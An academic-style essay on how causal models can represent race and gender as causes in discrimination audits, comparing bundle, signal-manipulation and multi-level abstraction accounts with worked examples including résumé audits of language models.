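In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, the political scientists Sen and Wasow (2016) return the treatment to race itself. They propose treating race as a bundle of elements that researchers can separate, rather than as a single unchangeable property. Researchers may be able to change one element even though nobody can change the whole bundle. Sen and Wasow describe one kind of study that exposes people to a racial cue, as the résumé experiment did, and another that examines differences in some changeable element within a racial group.

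Lecture slides by Wasow and Sen (2025), *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, say that the chosen element should be relevant to the research question and open to change. The best candidates partly make up race and also correlate closely with it. Surnames can correlate very closely with race. About 90 percent of people called Washington are Black, and 98 percent of people called Yoder are White. The slides also report research finding that in Haiti, where most people identify as Black, skin tone, an element of race, explains more economic variation than ethnic and racial categories do, whereas in Guatemala the categories play a larger role.

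Unlike on the perception view, features such as names can be constituents of race on this account, and an experiment can still vary one of them. Weinberger objects that Sen and Wasow do not explain what qualifies an element for the bundle or how the elements are related to the whole. Their account therefore cannot explain why Bertrand and Mullainathan changed names in the way they did. Replacing Katie with Claire changes a name just as much as replacing Emily with Lakisha, but only the second replacement changes what the employer learns about race. Weinberger concludes that the name works as a proxy for race and is therefore distinct from it.

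The advice to choose elements that correlate closely with race is a partial answer, since it would rule out swapping Katie for Claire. But a close correlation also makes a name a good proxy for race, so it cannot show that the name is a part of race. Even if the name is a part, changing it does not change the whole, and the experiment measures the effect of one element in the presence of all the others.

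### Setting a signal to the value it would have had

Weinberger's own proposal, signal manipulation, involves a category C (such as race), a signal S (such as the name on a résumé) and an outcome Y (such as a callback). The signal must reliably track the category, so that a person in category c would have the signal s, and the same person in category c′ would have the signal s′. The researcher changes S from s to s′ and attributes any resulting change in Y to C.

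An ordinary intervention on the name could use any pair of names, including Katie and Claire, and the assigned name would carry no information about race. In a signal manipulation, the researcher also overrides the applicant's actual name, but chooses the new one based on how names track race outside the experiment. A Black applicant gets a name they would plausibly have had if they had been White. The applicant remains Black, but the name is changed as if it were still tracking race.

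The indirect effect in the hiring model used the same device, since it gave men the certificate as often as women hold it. For simplicity, suppose that race is an ordinary cause of a person's name and affects callbacks only through it. The indirect effect is then the whole effect:

Σ<sub>s</sub> E(Y | s) × [P(s | c′) − P(s | c)].

How much race affects callbacks through names depends on how reliably names track race. Suppose employers call back 10 percent of applicants with White-sounding names and 6 percent of applicants with Black-sounding names. If every name matched its owner's race, being Black would lower an applicant's chance of a callback by 4 percentage points. But if 90 percent of White applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants have White-sounding names, the average reduction due to names is (0.9 − 0.3) × 4 = 2.4 points. An audit that uses only distinctive names measures the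 4-point reduction, which applies to applicants whose names reveal their race.

Weinberger's scheme does not depend on who perceived what, or when. Researchers could in principle measure the same effect by changing different signals, provided that they change enough of them to account for the whole relevant route from category to decision. The scheme also covers studies in which nobody alters a signal directly. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) compared racial disparities in police traffic stops by day and by night. They assumed that officers cannot identify a driver's race in the dark before stopping the car, so they used the disparity at night as a benchmark for what would happen without discrimination. A larger disparity by day is then evidence that officers take race into account. This design varies whether the signals reach the officer, but no driver appears to be of a different race, and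 it would be hard to name any one variable that changes.

The inference depends on the assumption that darkness hides a driver's race from officers. If street lighting lets officers see drivers, or if the type of car suggests the driver's race at any hour, some signals of race still reach officers at night and the comparison will understate discrimination. The mix of drivers on the road must also be the same in daylight and darkness, or the benchmark will be wrong for reasons unrelated to the police.

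### Whether a status reduces to its signs

Calling names signals of an attribute may not avoid the dispute about what constitutes it. Mossé and colleagues argue that if every feature is called a signal, nothing remains to constitute the attribute. For example, names, dress, speech and schooling can all be signs of a person's gender only if there is something else for them to be signs of.

Weinberger answers with the example of a painting. Suppose someone doubts that authenticity affects the price of art. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to test this, but one can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The label is false, but the test is informative because the painting has the label it would normally have if it were a forgery. It is a social fact that people pay far more for an original than for a nearly indistinguishable copy. Yet authenticity is distinct from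 its label, because buyers ultimately care whether the painting is authentic. Weinberger thinks race is similar in that people understand it as a status separate from the signs by which others detect it, as a Royal's rank is separate from the purple cape.

The painting example shows that a socially constructed status need not reduce to its signs, but it does not show what the status consists in. Who painted a painting settles whether it is authentic. On the thin version of constructivism, ancestry and appearance could likewise settle a person's race. On the thick version, and on many accounts of gender, no fact independent of the social features settles membership, so some of those features must be constituents of the status. Weinberger deliberately takes no position on the nature of race and expects a fair amount of vagueness in who belongs to which race.

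A feature can also be both a part of an attribute and a signal of it. Going to Mass may be part of being Catholic, and neighbours can also infer from it that someone is Catholic. If names or clothes work like this for gender, S is not distinct from C, and it is inaccurate to say that the test changes one while the other stays the same.

Weinberger himself sets two further limits. The first applies when there is no clear end to the list of signals a test would have to change. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some academics commissioned a play in which a man performed Hillary Clinton's part and a woman performed Donald Trump's, with the same words and gestures. Many spectators reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to Clinton herself, and some wondered why he smiled so much. A better test might have him smile less, but every other gesture that people interpret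 in light of gender would then need adjusting. Eventually, the question of how Clinton would have fared as a man can no longer be separated from the question of how society treats male and female politicians. A résumé avoids this problem because it conveys so little information about the applicant.

The other limit, which Weinberger concedes, is that signal manipulation cannot separate race from class when a name suggests both, as Bria and Tamika do. Whoever chooses the names has already decided which class differences belong to the racial contrast.

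### Swapping a name in an application to an AI system

Suppose an auditor gives a language model many pairs of identical applications, one under the name Greg and the other under Jamal, and the model consistently scores the ones under Jamal lower. On the bundle account, the auditor can report how much changing the name lowers the score. That claim is modest and well supported, but it does not extend to dialect or home address without further tests. To call the result an effect of race, the auditor must also explain why names belong in the bundle.

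The signal account allows the auditor to make a claim about race itself, that the system treats applicants differently by race to the extent that their names convey it. For this, the auditor needs evidence that the names track race among real applicants. The auditor must also check that a college or neighbourhood listed elsewhere in the application does not reveal the applicant's race after the name is changed.

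The name must also affect the score because it signals race, as a purple cape earns deference only because it signals that the wearer is a Royal. A model might instead score a name lower because it belongs to a notorious criminal in the training text. Testing many names from each group and comparing names within each group would expose most such cases, but it would not separate the effect of race from that of class.

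On the perception account, the auditor would have to say that the model took one applicant to be White and the other to be Black. Some of Greiner's reasoning about timing carries over, because the auditor fixes the text of the application before the model computes anything from it. If the model gives Jamal's degree less weight than Greg's, the lower weight is part of the effect. Many language models also process text in order, so a name at the top can influence how the model processes the degree below it, but not the other way round.

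Still, this computation need not include anything that corresponds to noticing the applicant's race. The model may combine the name with the college and the address in many small steps, none of which represents race. The evidence about pushing and clothing comes from experiments on people, so it doesn't settle how a model combines such features.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish perceiving race from being exposed to a cue, and argue that a study of exposure should not be presented as a study of race perception. A name swap establishes only exposure. The auditor could add a version of the first stage that Rose recommends by asking the model to guess each applicant's race, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in Chicago to classify names. But a model that can identify race when asked may not use that information when it scores an application.

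Defining "perception" by its role can give the term a clear meaning for a model. In this sense, a model perceives race if some internal state responds to race across many different cues and changing that state changes the model's decisions. Finding out whether a particular model has such a state requires examining its internal representations, because it can't be determined by comparing scores.

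## The view that the attribute is an aggregate of lower-level features

Tests based on the perception, bundle and signal views all target something close to the attribute rather than the whole attribute. Mossé and colleagues want race and gender themselves to count as causes, partly because American discrimination law refers to treatment because of race or sex, not because of a perception of either. They think critics and defenders of causal testing both assume that every variable relevant to a case must go into one causal model, which describes the case at one level of detail. They call this the single-level assumption. If we drop it, gender and first names can both appear in causal models, as long as they appear in different ones.

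On this view, changing a person's gender means changing some of the lower-level features that make it up, often several together. Someone who had identified as a man would plausibly have changed gender if they changed their name from Andrew to Anne, adopted "she" and "her", began wearing skirts and make-up, and enrolled at a women's university. Gender causes an outcome if such a change in the lower-level features changes the outcome.

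### Alignment and causal consistency

In the pecking bird example, the low-level model has a variable for the exact shade of an object (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) and another for whether the bird pecks. The high-level model replaces the shade with a coarse colour, red or blue. An alignment is a function, written τ, that maps the values of lower-level variables to the values of higher-level ones. Here it maps crimson and scarlet to red, maps cyan and turquoise to blue, and leaves pecking unchanged. An alignment can also combine several variables into one or leave some out.

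Almost any function of this sort counts as an alignment, even one that maps crimson and cyan to "red". A useful alignment must also be causally consistent, which means that intervening below and then aligning gives the same result as aligning first and intervening above. The condition goes back to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), by Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues. For every low-level intervention I, it requires that

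τ(P<sub>low</sub>(I)) = P<sub>high</sub>(τ(I)).

On the left, P<sub>low</sub>(I) is the probability distribution over the low-level variables after the intervention, which τ translates into high-level terms. On the right, τ translates the intervention itself, and the high-level model gives the resulting distribution. If the two sides are equal for every intervention, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the low-level one.

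We can check this by hand with invented numbers. Suppose the bird pecks at 90 percent of crimson objects, 90 percent of scarlet ones, and 5 percent of cyan and turquoise ones. In the high-level model, it pecks at 90 percent of red objects and 5 percent of blue ones. Painting an object crimson in the low-level model gives "crimson and pecked" with probability 90 percent and "crimson and not pecked" with probability 10 percent. The alignment turns these into "red and pecked" and "red and not pecked", with the same probabilities. The other route translates do(crimson) into do(red) and applies it in the high-level model, which also gives 90 and 10 percent. Scarlet gives the same result, and for cyan and turquoise both routes give 5 and 95 percent. Interventions that stop the bird from pecking also pass, provided red objects are as common in the high-level model as crimson and scarlet ones together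 are in the low-level model.

If the bird pecked at 90 percent of crimson objects and only 60 percent of scarlet ones, no high-level equation could pass the test. Painting an object crimson and painting it scarlet both translate into do(red), and the high-level model has only one pecking rate for red. Consistency therefore requires all shades of red to have the same effect on pecking. They might still differ in other effects, such as the price of the pigment.

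### Modularity within and between levels

An object still cannot be both crimson and blue when the two colour variables are in separate models. Changing whether an object is red still requires changing its shade, and Mossé and colleagues describe this non-modularity between levels as benign.

They are right about this. Modularity matters for tests of direct effects, and nobody needs to run such a test on redness and crimson, because being crimson is a way of being red, not an effect of it. The alignment represents this relation as a fixed correspondence, unlike a causal equation, which an intervention can replace.

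Each model still has to be modular by itself. The low-level model can contain both an applicant's name and college because every combination is possible, including an Andrew who attended Barnard. It cannot contain both "college attended" and "attended a women's college", because setting the first to Barnard determines the second. The high-level model can contain gender along with its causes and effects, such as whether an employer offers an interview, but none of the features that constitute gender.

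Under this restriction, if an applicant's choice of department is a constituent of sex, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's Berkeley argument implies, the high-level model cannot include both, so an analyst cannot use it to state Pearl's direct effect of sex with department held fixed. The analyst can still describe a low-level change that turns a male applicant into a female one without changing the department. But many other low-level changes would also alter the applicant's sex, and the analyst has to explain why this one is the right comparison.

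Separating the levels also lets auditors vary gender while holding one of its constituents fixed. In a single-level model, the auditor would have to treat any feature held fixed as separate from gender. This is awkward for the experiment in which a man and a woman both attend interviews in skirts, because its purpose depends on the idea that standards of dress are part of gender. With two levels, the auditor can count dress as a constituent of gender and still keep it the same for both applicants. A feature that the auditor alters to change gender must be a constituent of it, but a feature that stays the same may or may not be.

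Mossé and colleagues present their proposal as a development of Sen and Wasow's bundle of elements. An alignment specifies how the elements relate to the whole, which Weinberger found missing from the bundle view. It can also explain why replacing Emily with Lakisha tests something that replacing Katie with Claire does not, since only the first replacement can contribute to a change in the value of "race". However, the framework does not determine which alignment is correct, which requires a theory of race or gender.

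### Two alignments for one résumé audit

To model a résumé audit, Mossé and colleagues start with a low-level model that contains all of an applicant's features and their influence on the employer's decision. They then use two alignments, each leading to a different high-level model.

The alignment τ<sub>gen</sub> maps the full set of features to a gender. It draws on constituents such as name, dress and education, and ignores features such as the applicant's birthday. The alignment τ<sub>audit</sub> maps the same set to a résumé, keeping only what appears on the page. Some features, such as the name, matter to both alignments. Dress matters only to τ<sub>gen</sub>, since it does not appear on a résumé, and a telephone number matters only to τ<sub>audit</sub>, since it has nothing to do with gender.

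Suppose an auditor writes résumé R<sub>1</sub> for Andrew and an otherwise identical résumé R<sub>2</sub> for Anne. Many different people could have sent each of them. Let A<sub>1</sub> be the set of all possible people with résumé R<sub>1</sub>, and A<sub>2</sub> the set of those with R<sub>2</sub>, where a "person" is a complete description of someone's features. Let Gen<sub>1</sub> and Gen<sub>2</sub> be the most common gender in each set, so that Gen<sub>1</sub> is man and Gen<sub>2</sub> is woman. If C stands for a callback, the argument is

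P(C | do(Gen<sub>1</sub>)) − P(C | do(Gen<sub>2</sub>))
= P(C | do(A<sub>1</sub>)) − P(C | do(A<sub>2</sub>))
= P(C | do(R<sub>1</sub>)) − P(C | do(R<sub>2</sub>)).

The top line is the effect of gender, and the bottom line is what the audit measures. Mossé and colleagues include only these two lines in their equation and describe the middle step in words.

Each step uses a different assumption:

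| Step | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From the résumés to the people who could have sent them | τ<sub>audit</sub> is causally consistent | The employer sees only the résumé |
| From those people to a gender | The most common gender can represent each set | How common each name is among men and women |
| From a change of people to the effect of gender | τ<sub>gen</sub> is causally consistent | A theory of what constitutes gender, plus evidence that its constituents have matching effects |

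Good experimental design ensures that the assumption about the résumé holds. The assumption fails if the employer looks the applicant up online, but it holds for a language model that receives only the text of the application. Choosing the most common gender is a simplification, and Mossé and colleagues mention that one could instead match a résumé to both genders in proportion to their frequency. The argument depends mainly on the assumption that τ<sub>gen</sub> is consistent, which no experimental design can guarantee.

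Taken literally, the assumptions conflict whenever an audit finds a gap. Suppose the employer calls back 12 percent of applications from Andrew and 9 percent of those from Anne. A name alone does not determine gender, so the low-level model includes a possible woman called Andrew. Because the employer sees only the résumé, she has the same 12 percent chance of a callback as any other Andrew, while a woman called Anne has a 9 percent chance. Yet if τ<sub>gen</sub> were exactly consistent, every way of being a woman would lead to the same callback rate. The two alignments can therefore both be exactly consistent only if the gap is zero or the résumé alone determines the applicant's gender.

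Qualifications cause a similar problem, since employers respond differently to men with strong résumés than to men with weak ones. This is easy to solve if qualifications are not part of gender, because the high-level model can then include them as a separate variable.

To handle the woman called Andrew, one has to weaken the requirement. *Abstracting Causal Models*, by Beckers and Halpern (2019), distinguishes stricter and looser kinds of abstraction, some of which cover only an allowed set of interventions. A researcher could allow only changes that produce applicants whose names fit their gender. The equation would then describe the effect of gender among those applicants, much as Weinberger's undiluted 4-point reduction applied to people whose names reveal their race. Another option, suggested by Mossé and colleagues, is to require consistency only up to a stated tolerance. They concede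 that their picture is oversimplified because a single change of gender can correspond to many changes in a person's features.

### Support for the assumption of consistency

The paper has changed on this point. In a 2025 draft, which uses race as its main example, Mossé and colleagues assume that the alignment is consistent because it tracks a real relation between race and its constituents. In a later manuscript on Mossé's website, which uses gender instead, they call it an open question whether changing gender by changing only a résumé is causally consistent, and they do not claim to have defended the assumptions an audit needs. However, they still write in one passage that the theory of gender behind the alignment "licenses" the assumption of consistency, which fits poorly with the rest of the manuscript.

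The later position is better, because a real relation between an attribute and its constituents does not guarantee that the constituents have the same effects. Suppose a second bird is trained to peck only at crimson. Scarlet is still a shade of red, and the alignment still tracks the relation between colours and shades, but it is no longer consistent, because painting a crimson object scarlet now stops the pecking. Mossé and colleagues include the missing condition in their description of the colour example, where they say that the first bird is insensitive to differences among the shades. We can learn from a theory of gender that names and colleges both help to constitute it, but we have to study an employer to find out whether it responds to them in the same way.

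The paper appears to be unpublished. Mossé's *Research Statement* links only to a preprint of it, and the publications listed on Mossé's page do not include it. The acknowledgments in the later manuscript include two anonymous reviewers for the philosophy journal *Noûs*, so the paper has probably been reviewed at least once.

Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) give the most direct response in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*. They accept that abstraction answers the modularity problem in theory, but point out that nobody had tested it empirically. The critics are still worried, and Hu restated the concern in a talk in April 2026.

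### Whether the difficulty has only moved

A critic could say that this proposal replaces the impossible requirement of isolating gender from its constituents with another impossible requirement, that all the constituents have the same effect. If changing the name and changing the college affect callbacks differently, "the effect of gender" seems as ill-defined as before.

Mossé and colleagues accept that consistency may fail, but they argue that such a failure would count against a particular alignment and would not show that causal models cannot represent discrimination at all. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), an earlier paper that Eberhardt co-wrote, likewise treats the existence of high-level causes in general as an empirical question, because one "cannot" define them "arbitrarily". It also allows that the high-level variables may turn out to be barely coarser than the low-level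 ones.

This answer succeeds against the modularity argument, which was meant to rule out causal models of discrimination before anyone collected data. An auditor can test consistency by changing names in some applications and colleges in others, then comparing the results. But the answer does not justify the ordinary claim that an audit measured the effect of gender, because if the results differ a lot, the auditor will have found several effects and will need a reason to combine them. Woodward (2026) reaches a similar view by a different route in *Race as a Cause*, which suggests that causal claims about a property nobody can manipulate are often unclear or need disambiguation.

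Mossé and colleagues cite two papers by Tolbert, who co-wrote the direct response, as casting doubt on a single alignment that stays consistent in every context. *Restricted Racial Realism* argues that race has varied and unstable effects across background circumstances, which makes it a poor basis for general explanations. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causation often fail. (Abstracts of both are on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers.) An alignment could still work in a narrower setting, such as callbacks for clerical jobs in one city.

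Data have not yet settled the matter. Huang and colleagues used an algorithm that estimates how people's features relate to an outcome and then groups profiles with similar results. They applied it to several datasets, including ones on a job-training programme and on voting, and report that it reliably reduced the number of categories needed. This shows that researchers can build useful aggregates from social data. But the algorithm groups profiles by similarity of outcome, so the groups need not correspond to races or genders. To test Mossé and colleagues' assumption, researchers would have to start with a plausible alignment for race or gender and check whether the features it groups together have similar effects.

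### Names whose meaning depends on the population

Another objection is that an alignment between a person's features and their gender cannot take only that person's features as input, because whether a name helps to make someone a man or a woman depends partly on who else has it.

The method of choosing the most common gender illustrates this. Suppose 1,000 people could have sent a certain résumé from an applicant called Robin, and 600 of them are women and 400 are men. The résumé then aligns with "woman". If the name becomes popular for boys, and 300 more men with the same résumé enter the population, there are 700 men and 600 women, so the résumé now aligns with "man" even though neither its text nor the original 1,000 people have changed.

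Bertrand and Mullainathan faced a version of this problem with Maurice and Jerome, the two names they dropped because people surveyed in Chicago associated them with Black people less strongly than birth records did. An alignment based on the birth records would have been wrong for employers who shared the Chicago respondents' view.

In the 2025 draft, Mossé and colleagues answer the objection with an analogy to virtual memory. A computer program refers to memory by numbered addresses, and the operating system keeps a table that links each address to a physical location and can change this table while the program runs. But at any moment, an address in use has a definite location, and an instruction to store a number there has a definite effect. Similarly, the connection between names and race can shift over time and still be definite when an auditor sends out a résumé.

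This is a good answer for experiments too small to change how people see a name. Researchers can treat the alignment as relative to a population and check consistency for interventions that leave that population unchanged. The answer does not cover a policy that would change the names, schools or jobs of a whole group, because the policy could change the alignment as well as the features. Treating the alignment this way also makes an audit's result specific to a time and place. A researcher who repeats the experiment twenty years later with the same names may be changing different attributes, or the same attribute to a different degree.

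Features other than names also raise this problem. Many theories explain social categories by relations between people, such as subordination, and by self-reinforcing patterns. But standard causal models represent causes as attributes of individuals and do not allow causal loops. Mossé describes a follow-up paper, *Causal Models for Social Constructions*, which tries to show through concrete examples how causal models can represent such categories.

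### Attributes that constitute one another

An alignment also needs a base of lower-level features. On some views, no such base exists, because race, class and gender are each partly made up of the others. On these views, what it is to be a woman depends on one's race and class, and what it is to be Black depends on one's gender. If so, one cannot first list the lower-level features and then build each attribute from them.

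Mossé and colleagues give two replies. Researchers could treat gender as an aggregate that includes race in one context, and race as an aggregate that includes gender in another. They also assume that their opponents do not doubt in principle that someone could specify how gender is built from lower-level features.

The suggestion about contexts works for studying one attribute at a time. It is less helpful when the question concerns both, for example whether an employer treats Black women worse than one would expect from its treatment of Black men and White women. One could then use a single high-level variable with values such as "Black woman" and "White man". This avoids having to separate the attributes, but it yields comparisons between combinations instead of separate effects for race and gender. The other reply sets the objection aside without answering it. That is a reasonable response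 to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who list constituents such as beliefs, schooling and career choices, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that no such list is possible.

The objection is easy to confuse with a milder one, that race and gender share constituents. For example, the name Lakisha conveys both that an applicant is Black and that she is a woman. Sharing constituents does not prevent race and gender from being aggregates. A high-level model can still contain them as separate variables, because the names Lakisha, Emily, Jamal and Greg cover all four combinations of the two attributes.

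### Alignments without social constructionism

The framework does not presuppose that race or gender is socially constructed. Mossé and colleagues find constructionism plausible for at least some protected attributes, but they adopt it mainly because their opponents do. Someone who thinks that race consists only in ancestry and appearance can use an alignment that includes those features and leaves out names and schools. A name is then not part of race, so race and the name can appear in the same model, and the auditor can treat the name as a signal, as Weinberger proposes. The two sides can thus state their disagreement about race as one about which features the alignment should include.

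One can also accept much of constructionism without treating race as an aggregate. In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) distinguishes membership of a racial category from the attributes that tend to go with it. Membership depends on actual or presumed descent, while neighbourhood, arrest record and other associated attributes give the category its social content. In Sen and Wasow's image, these attributes are the sticks and membership is the string that ties them together. A White arrestee from a mostly Black neighbourhood is unusual but still White. Every combination of membership and associated attributes is therefore possible, so one model can contain both.

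Leavitt's main claim is that researchers can estimate an effect of race without holding those attributes equal. Suppose the two groups in the earlier hiring example were racial groups, with the same figures. If the researcher gives both groups the overall rate of certification, 50 percent, the effect of belonging to the disadvantaged group is 0.5 × (30 − 50) + 0.5 × (10 − 20) = −15 points. If each group keeps its own rate, the effect is 18 − 38 = −20 points. Leavitt regards both as causal effects of race on the employer's decision, and considers the choice between them a substantive decision about what to study. That choice can change a study's conclusion. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on political campaigns in Spanish and found that Hispanic voters preferred Hispanic candidates if the candidates' other attributes varied with ethnicity, but had no detectable preference if those attributes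 were held equal.

This approach avoids having to show that different constituents have the same effect, because the researcher specifies how to weight the associated attributes. However, it needs a criterion of membership that is separate from those attributes. Descent may provide one for race, though proponents of thick constructivism could object that the attributes themselves help determine who belongs. Descent cannot provide one for gender. If a person's gender consists in features such as name, dress and how others treat them, no separate criterion unites those features, and an account of gender's effects has to explain how they combine.

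## When an aggregated attribute has a well-defined effect

Total blood cholesterol shows how an aggregate can lack a well-defined effect. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease and ran trials of diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease, while others found that it led to less. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues trace the conflict to the two kinds of cholesterol in that total. According to the medical consensus they cite, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) raises the risk of heart disease and high-density lipoprotein (HDL) lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise total cholesterol by the same amount but have opposite effects on heart disease, depending on how much of each kind they add.

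Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, worked through the problem with invented numbers. Each kind of cholesterol is either low or high. The total is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. They gave two versions of the risk of heart disease:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk, first version | Risk, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
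| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium. In the first version, the patient's risk becomes 10 percent if only HDL is high and 80 percent if only LDL is high. In the population, 20 percent of people have high HDL and 40 percent have high LDL, independently of each other, and the overall risk is about 48 percent. Setting the total to medium could therefore help the patient a great deal or do serious harm. Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation, because the value of the aggregate does not determine the values of the variables that make it up.

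They suggest several honest ways to report the effect. A researcher can give both figures, assign probabilities to the underlying settings, or answer "can't tell". Reporting only one figure would be misleading, yet a randomized trial of one drug does that. It gives a clean estimate, and the data don't show that another drug with the same effect on the total would have given a different one. A résumé audit that varies only first names has the same limitation.

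In the second version, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30 percent risk of heart disease, so the total has a single effect on heart disease. But the example also includes another illness that depends only on HDL. Its risk is 20 percent when HDL is low and 90 percent when HDL is high, so setting the total to medium could have either of two effects on it. Whether an aggregate has a well-defined effect therefore depends on the outcome. Gender could have the same effect on callbacks whichever features make it up, while its effect on starting salaries varies with those features.

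A standard causal model cannot contain HDL, LDL and their total together, because it would allow an intervention that sets all three to values that do not add up. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends standard models with constraints that exclude impossible settings and a new kind of intervention that disconnects a variable from its causal equation. Mossé and colleagues propose separate models for the two levels, which makes this extension unnecessary. But we then need to know whether we can set each high-level variable while holding the others fixed, and whether each setting has only one effect. Modularity in the lower-level model does not guarantee either. HDL and LDL can take any combination of values, yet in the first version their total has no single effect.

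### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Formal definitions of causal consistency vary in strictness. The weakest is Rubenstein and colleagues' original notion, the *exact transformation*, which requires consistency only for a list of permitted low-level interventions. Besides the alignment τ, it uses a separate map ω from each permitted intervention to a high-level one.

Every intervention in the high-level model must also have at least one low-level counterpart under ω, and ω must preserve order. For example, removing two light bulbs from a room extends the removal of the first, so the translation of removing both must extend the translation of removing the first. If ω did not preserve order, doing nothing at the low level could count as an intervention at the high level.

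The conditions for an exact transformation are easy to satisfy when few interventions are permitted. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern describe two unrelated models that each have only one possible outcome and permit no intervention except changing nothing. Mapping each model's outcome to the other's makes each model an exact transformation of the other. The conditions are nearly as easy to satisfy in an audit that permits only two résumés, one from Andrew and one from Anne. A high-level model can always assign Andrew's callback rate to men and Anne's to women, because the audit includes no other man or woman whose callback rate could differ.

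Beckers and Halpern tighten the definition in steps. A *uniform transformation* has to work for every probability distribution over the background conditions, which prevents anyone from hiding differences between the models by choosing a convenient distribution, though they can still do so by choosing a convenient ω. Suppose that X<sub>2</sub> copies X<sub>1</sub> in one model, while in another the two variables are unrelated. If ω pairs "set X<sub>1</sub> to 1" in the first model with "set both variables to 1" in the second, and does the same for 0, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though only the first contains a causal relation between the variables.

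An *abstraction* removes this freedom by deriving ω from τ. A low-level intervention counts as setting a high-level variable to some value only if τ maps the low-level states it leaves possible to exactly the high-level states with that value. Every high-level state must also correspond to at least one low-level state.

Under this definition, an intervention can count as doing nothing at the high level even when it changes the high-level variables, which is a problem for audits. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an object whose velocity, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, since velocity and height can still vary, so it counts as doing nothing at the high level. But setting the mass does change the object's energies, so consistency fails. They restore consistency by permitting only interventions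 that set all three quantities together.

Changing a first name is like changing the mass. If a woman can be called Andrew, giving an applicant that name leaves both genders possible. The name change therefore does not count as an intervention on gender unless the auditor also fixes other features or excludes mismatches between name and gender.

A *strong abstraction* adds the modularity that a high-level model needs by requiring every intervention on the high-level variables, alone or in any combination, to have a low-level counterpart. A *constructive abstraction* also divides the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable and one for the variables that the high-level model leaves out. Each high-level variable depends only on its own group.

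Beckers and Halpern illustrate this with an election in which 99 voters fall into three groups of 33. Members of a group respond alike to campaign advertisements, so the high-level model can replace individual votes with each group's total. The high-level model has no intervention that corresponds to changing a single vote, because one vote does not determine the group's total. They expected constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice, and conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, apart from some technical conditions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), which reuses the election example, calls constructive abstraction perhaps the paradigmatic notion and particularly useful for AI models.

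### Aggregates built from effects

These definitions take an alignment as given and test it. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt instead build the aggregate from the effects. They put two low-level states, i<sub>1</sub> and i<sub>2</sub>, in the same class if

P(j | set i<sub>1</sub>) = P(j | set i<sub>2</sub>) for every outcome j.

The classes become the values of a high-level variable. Setting this variable to a value means producing any state in the corresponding class, since the classes are defined so that all states in a class have the same effects. Chalupka and his co-authors prove that this is the coarsest grouping that loses no information about how the low-level states affect the outcome.

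In the first version of the cholesterol example, the four combinations of HDL and LDL have four different risks of heart disease, so each is in its own class. In the second version, the two combinations with a medium total share a class, and the classes match the values of total cholesterol. If the outcome also includes the illness that depends on HDL, these two combinations are in different classes again.

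The original example is a simulated experiment on how images affect neurons. A horizontal bar in an image produces a pulse of neural activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar produces a rhythm with probability 0.8. A vertical bar therefore has a well-defined effect on the rhythm, but its effect on the pulse is ambiguous, because an image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0.8 if it also contains a horizontal bar and never produces one otherwise. Adding a variable for the horizontal bar to the high-level model removes this ambiguity.

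Some apparent failures of consistency in audits may have the same remedy. Suppose employers respond differently to graduates of two women's colleges because one college is more prestigious. If the high-level model includes prestige, gender may still have a single effect at each level of prestige.

We can also use effect-based classes to test an alignment that comes from a theory of gender. With qualifications fixed, gender has a well-defined effect on an employer's decision if all the profiles that count as women under the theory fall into one class and all those that count as men fall into one class. If both groups fall into the same class, the effect is zero.

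### Averages

For averages, Rubenstein and colleagues give an exact condition. Let W<sub>1</sub>, …, W<sub>n</sub> be low-level causes and Z<sub>1</sub>, …, Z<sub>m</sub> their effects, with

Z<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub>W<sub>j</sub> + F<sub>i</sub>,

where A<sub>ij</sub> is the influence of cause j on effect i, and F<sub>i</sub> is noise. The permitted interventions set all the causes, all the effects, both or neither. The model that contains only the two averages is an exact transformation if every column of A has the same sum a, which means that every cause has the same total influence. Then

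average Z = (an/m) × average W + average F.

(The theorem as printed has a/m, which omits the factor n. Beckers and Halpern give the correct coefficient.) The condition is also necessary, because if two causes had different total influence, moving one unit from one to the other would change the average of Z without changing the average of W.

Suppose three interviewers rate an applicant, and each deducts points according to how feminine the applicant's name and hobbies seem to be. Both features have a numerical score, and each interviewer deducts the following number of points per unit:

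| | Name | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Interviewer 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Interviewer 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 |

An applicant who scores 2 for name and 0 for hobbies loses 2, 4 and 6 points, an average of 4. An applicant who scores 0 for name and 2 for hobbies loses 8, 0 and 4 points, which also averages 4. Both applicants have an average femininity score of 1, so the formula gives 6 × 2/3 × 1 = 4 for each. The averages fit a consistent model even though the interviewers disagree about each applicant.

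If the third interviewer deducts 5 points per unit for hobbies instead of 2, the second column adds up to 9, and the applicant with feminine hobbies loses 8, 0 and 10 points, an average of 6. The same average femininity now leads to a loss of either 4 or 6 points.

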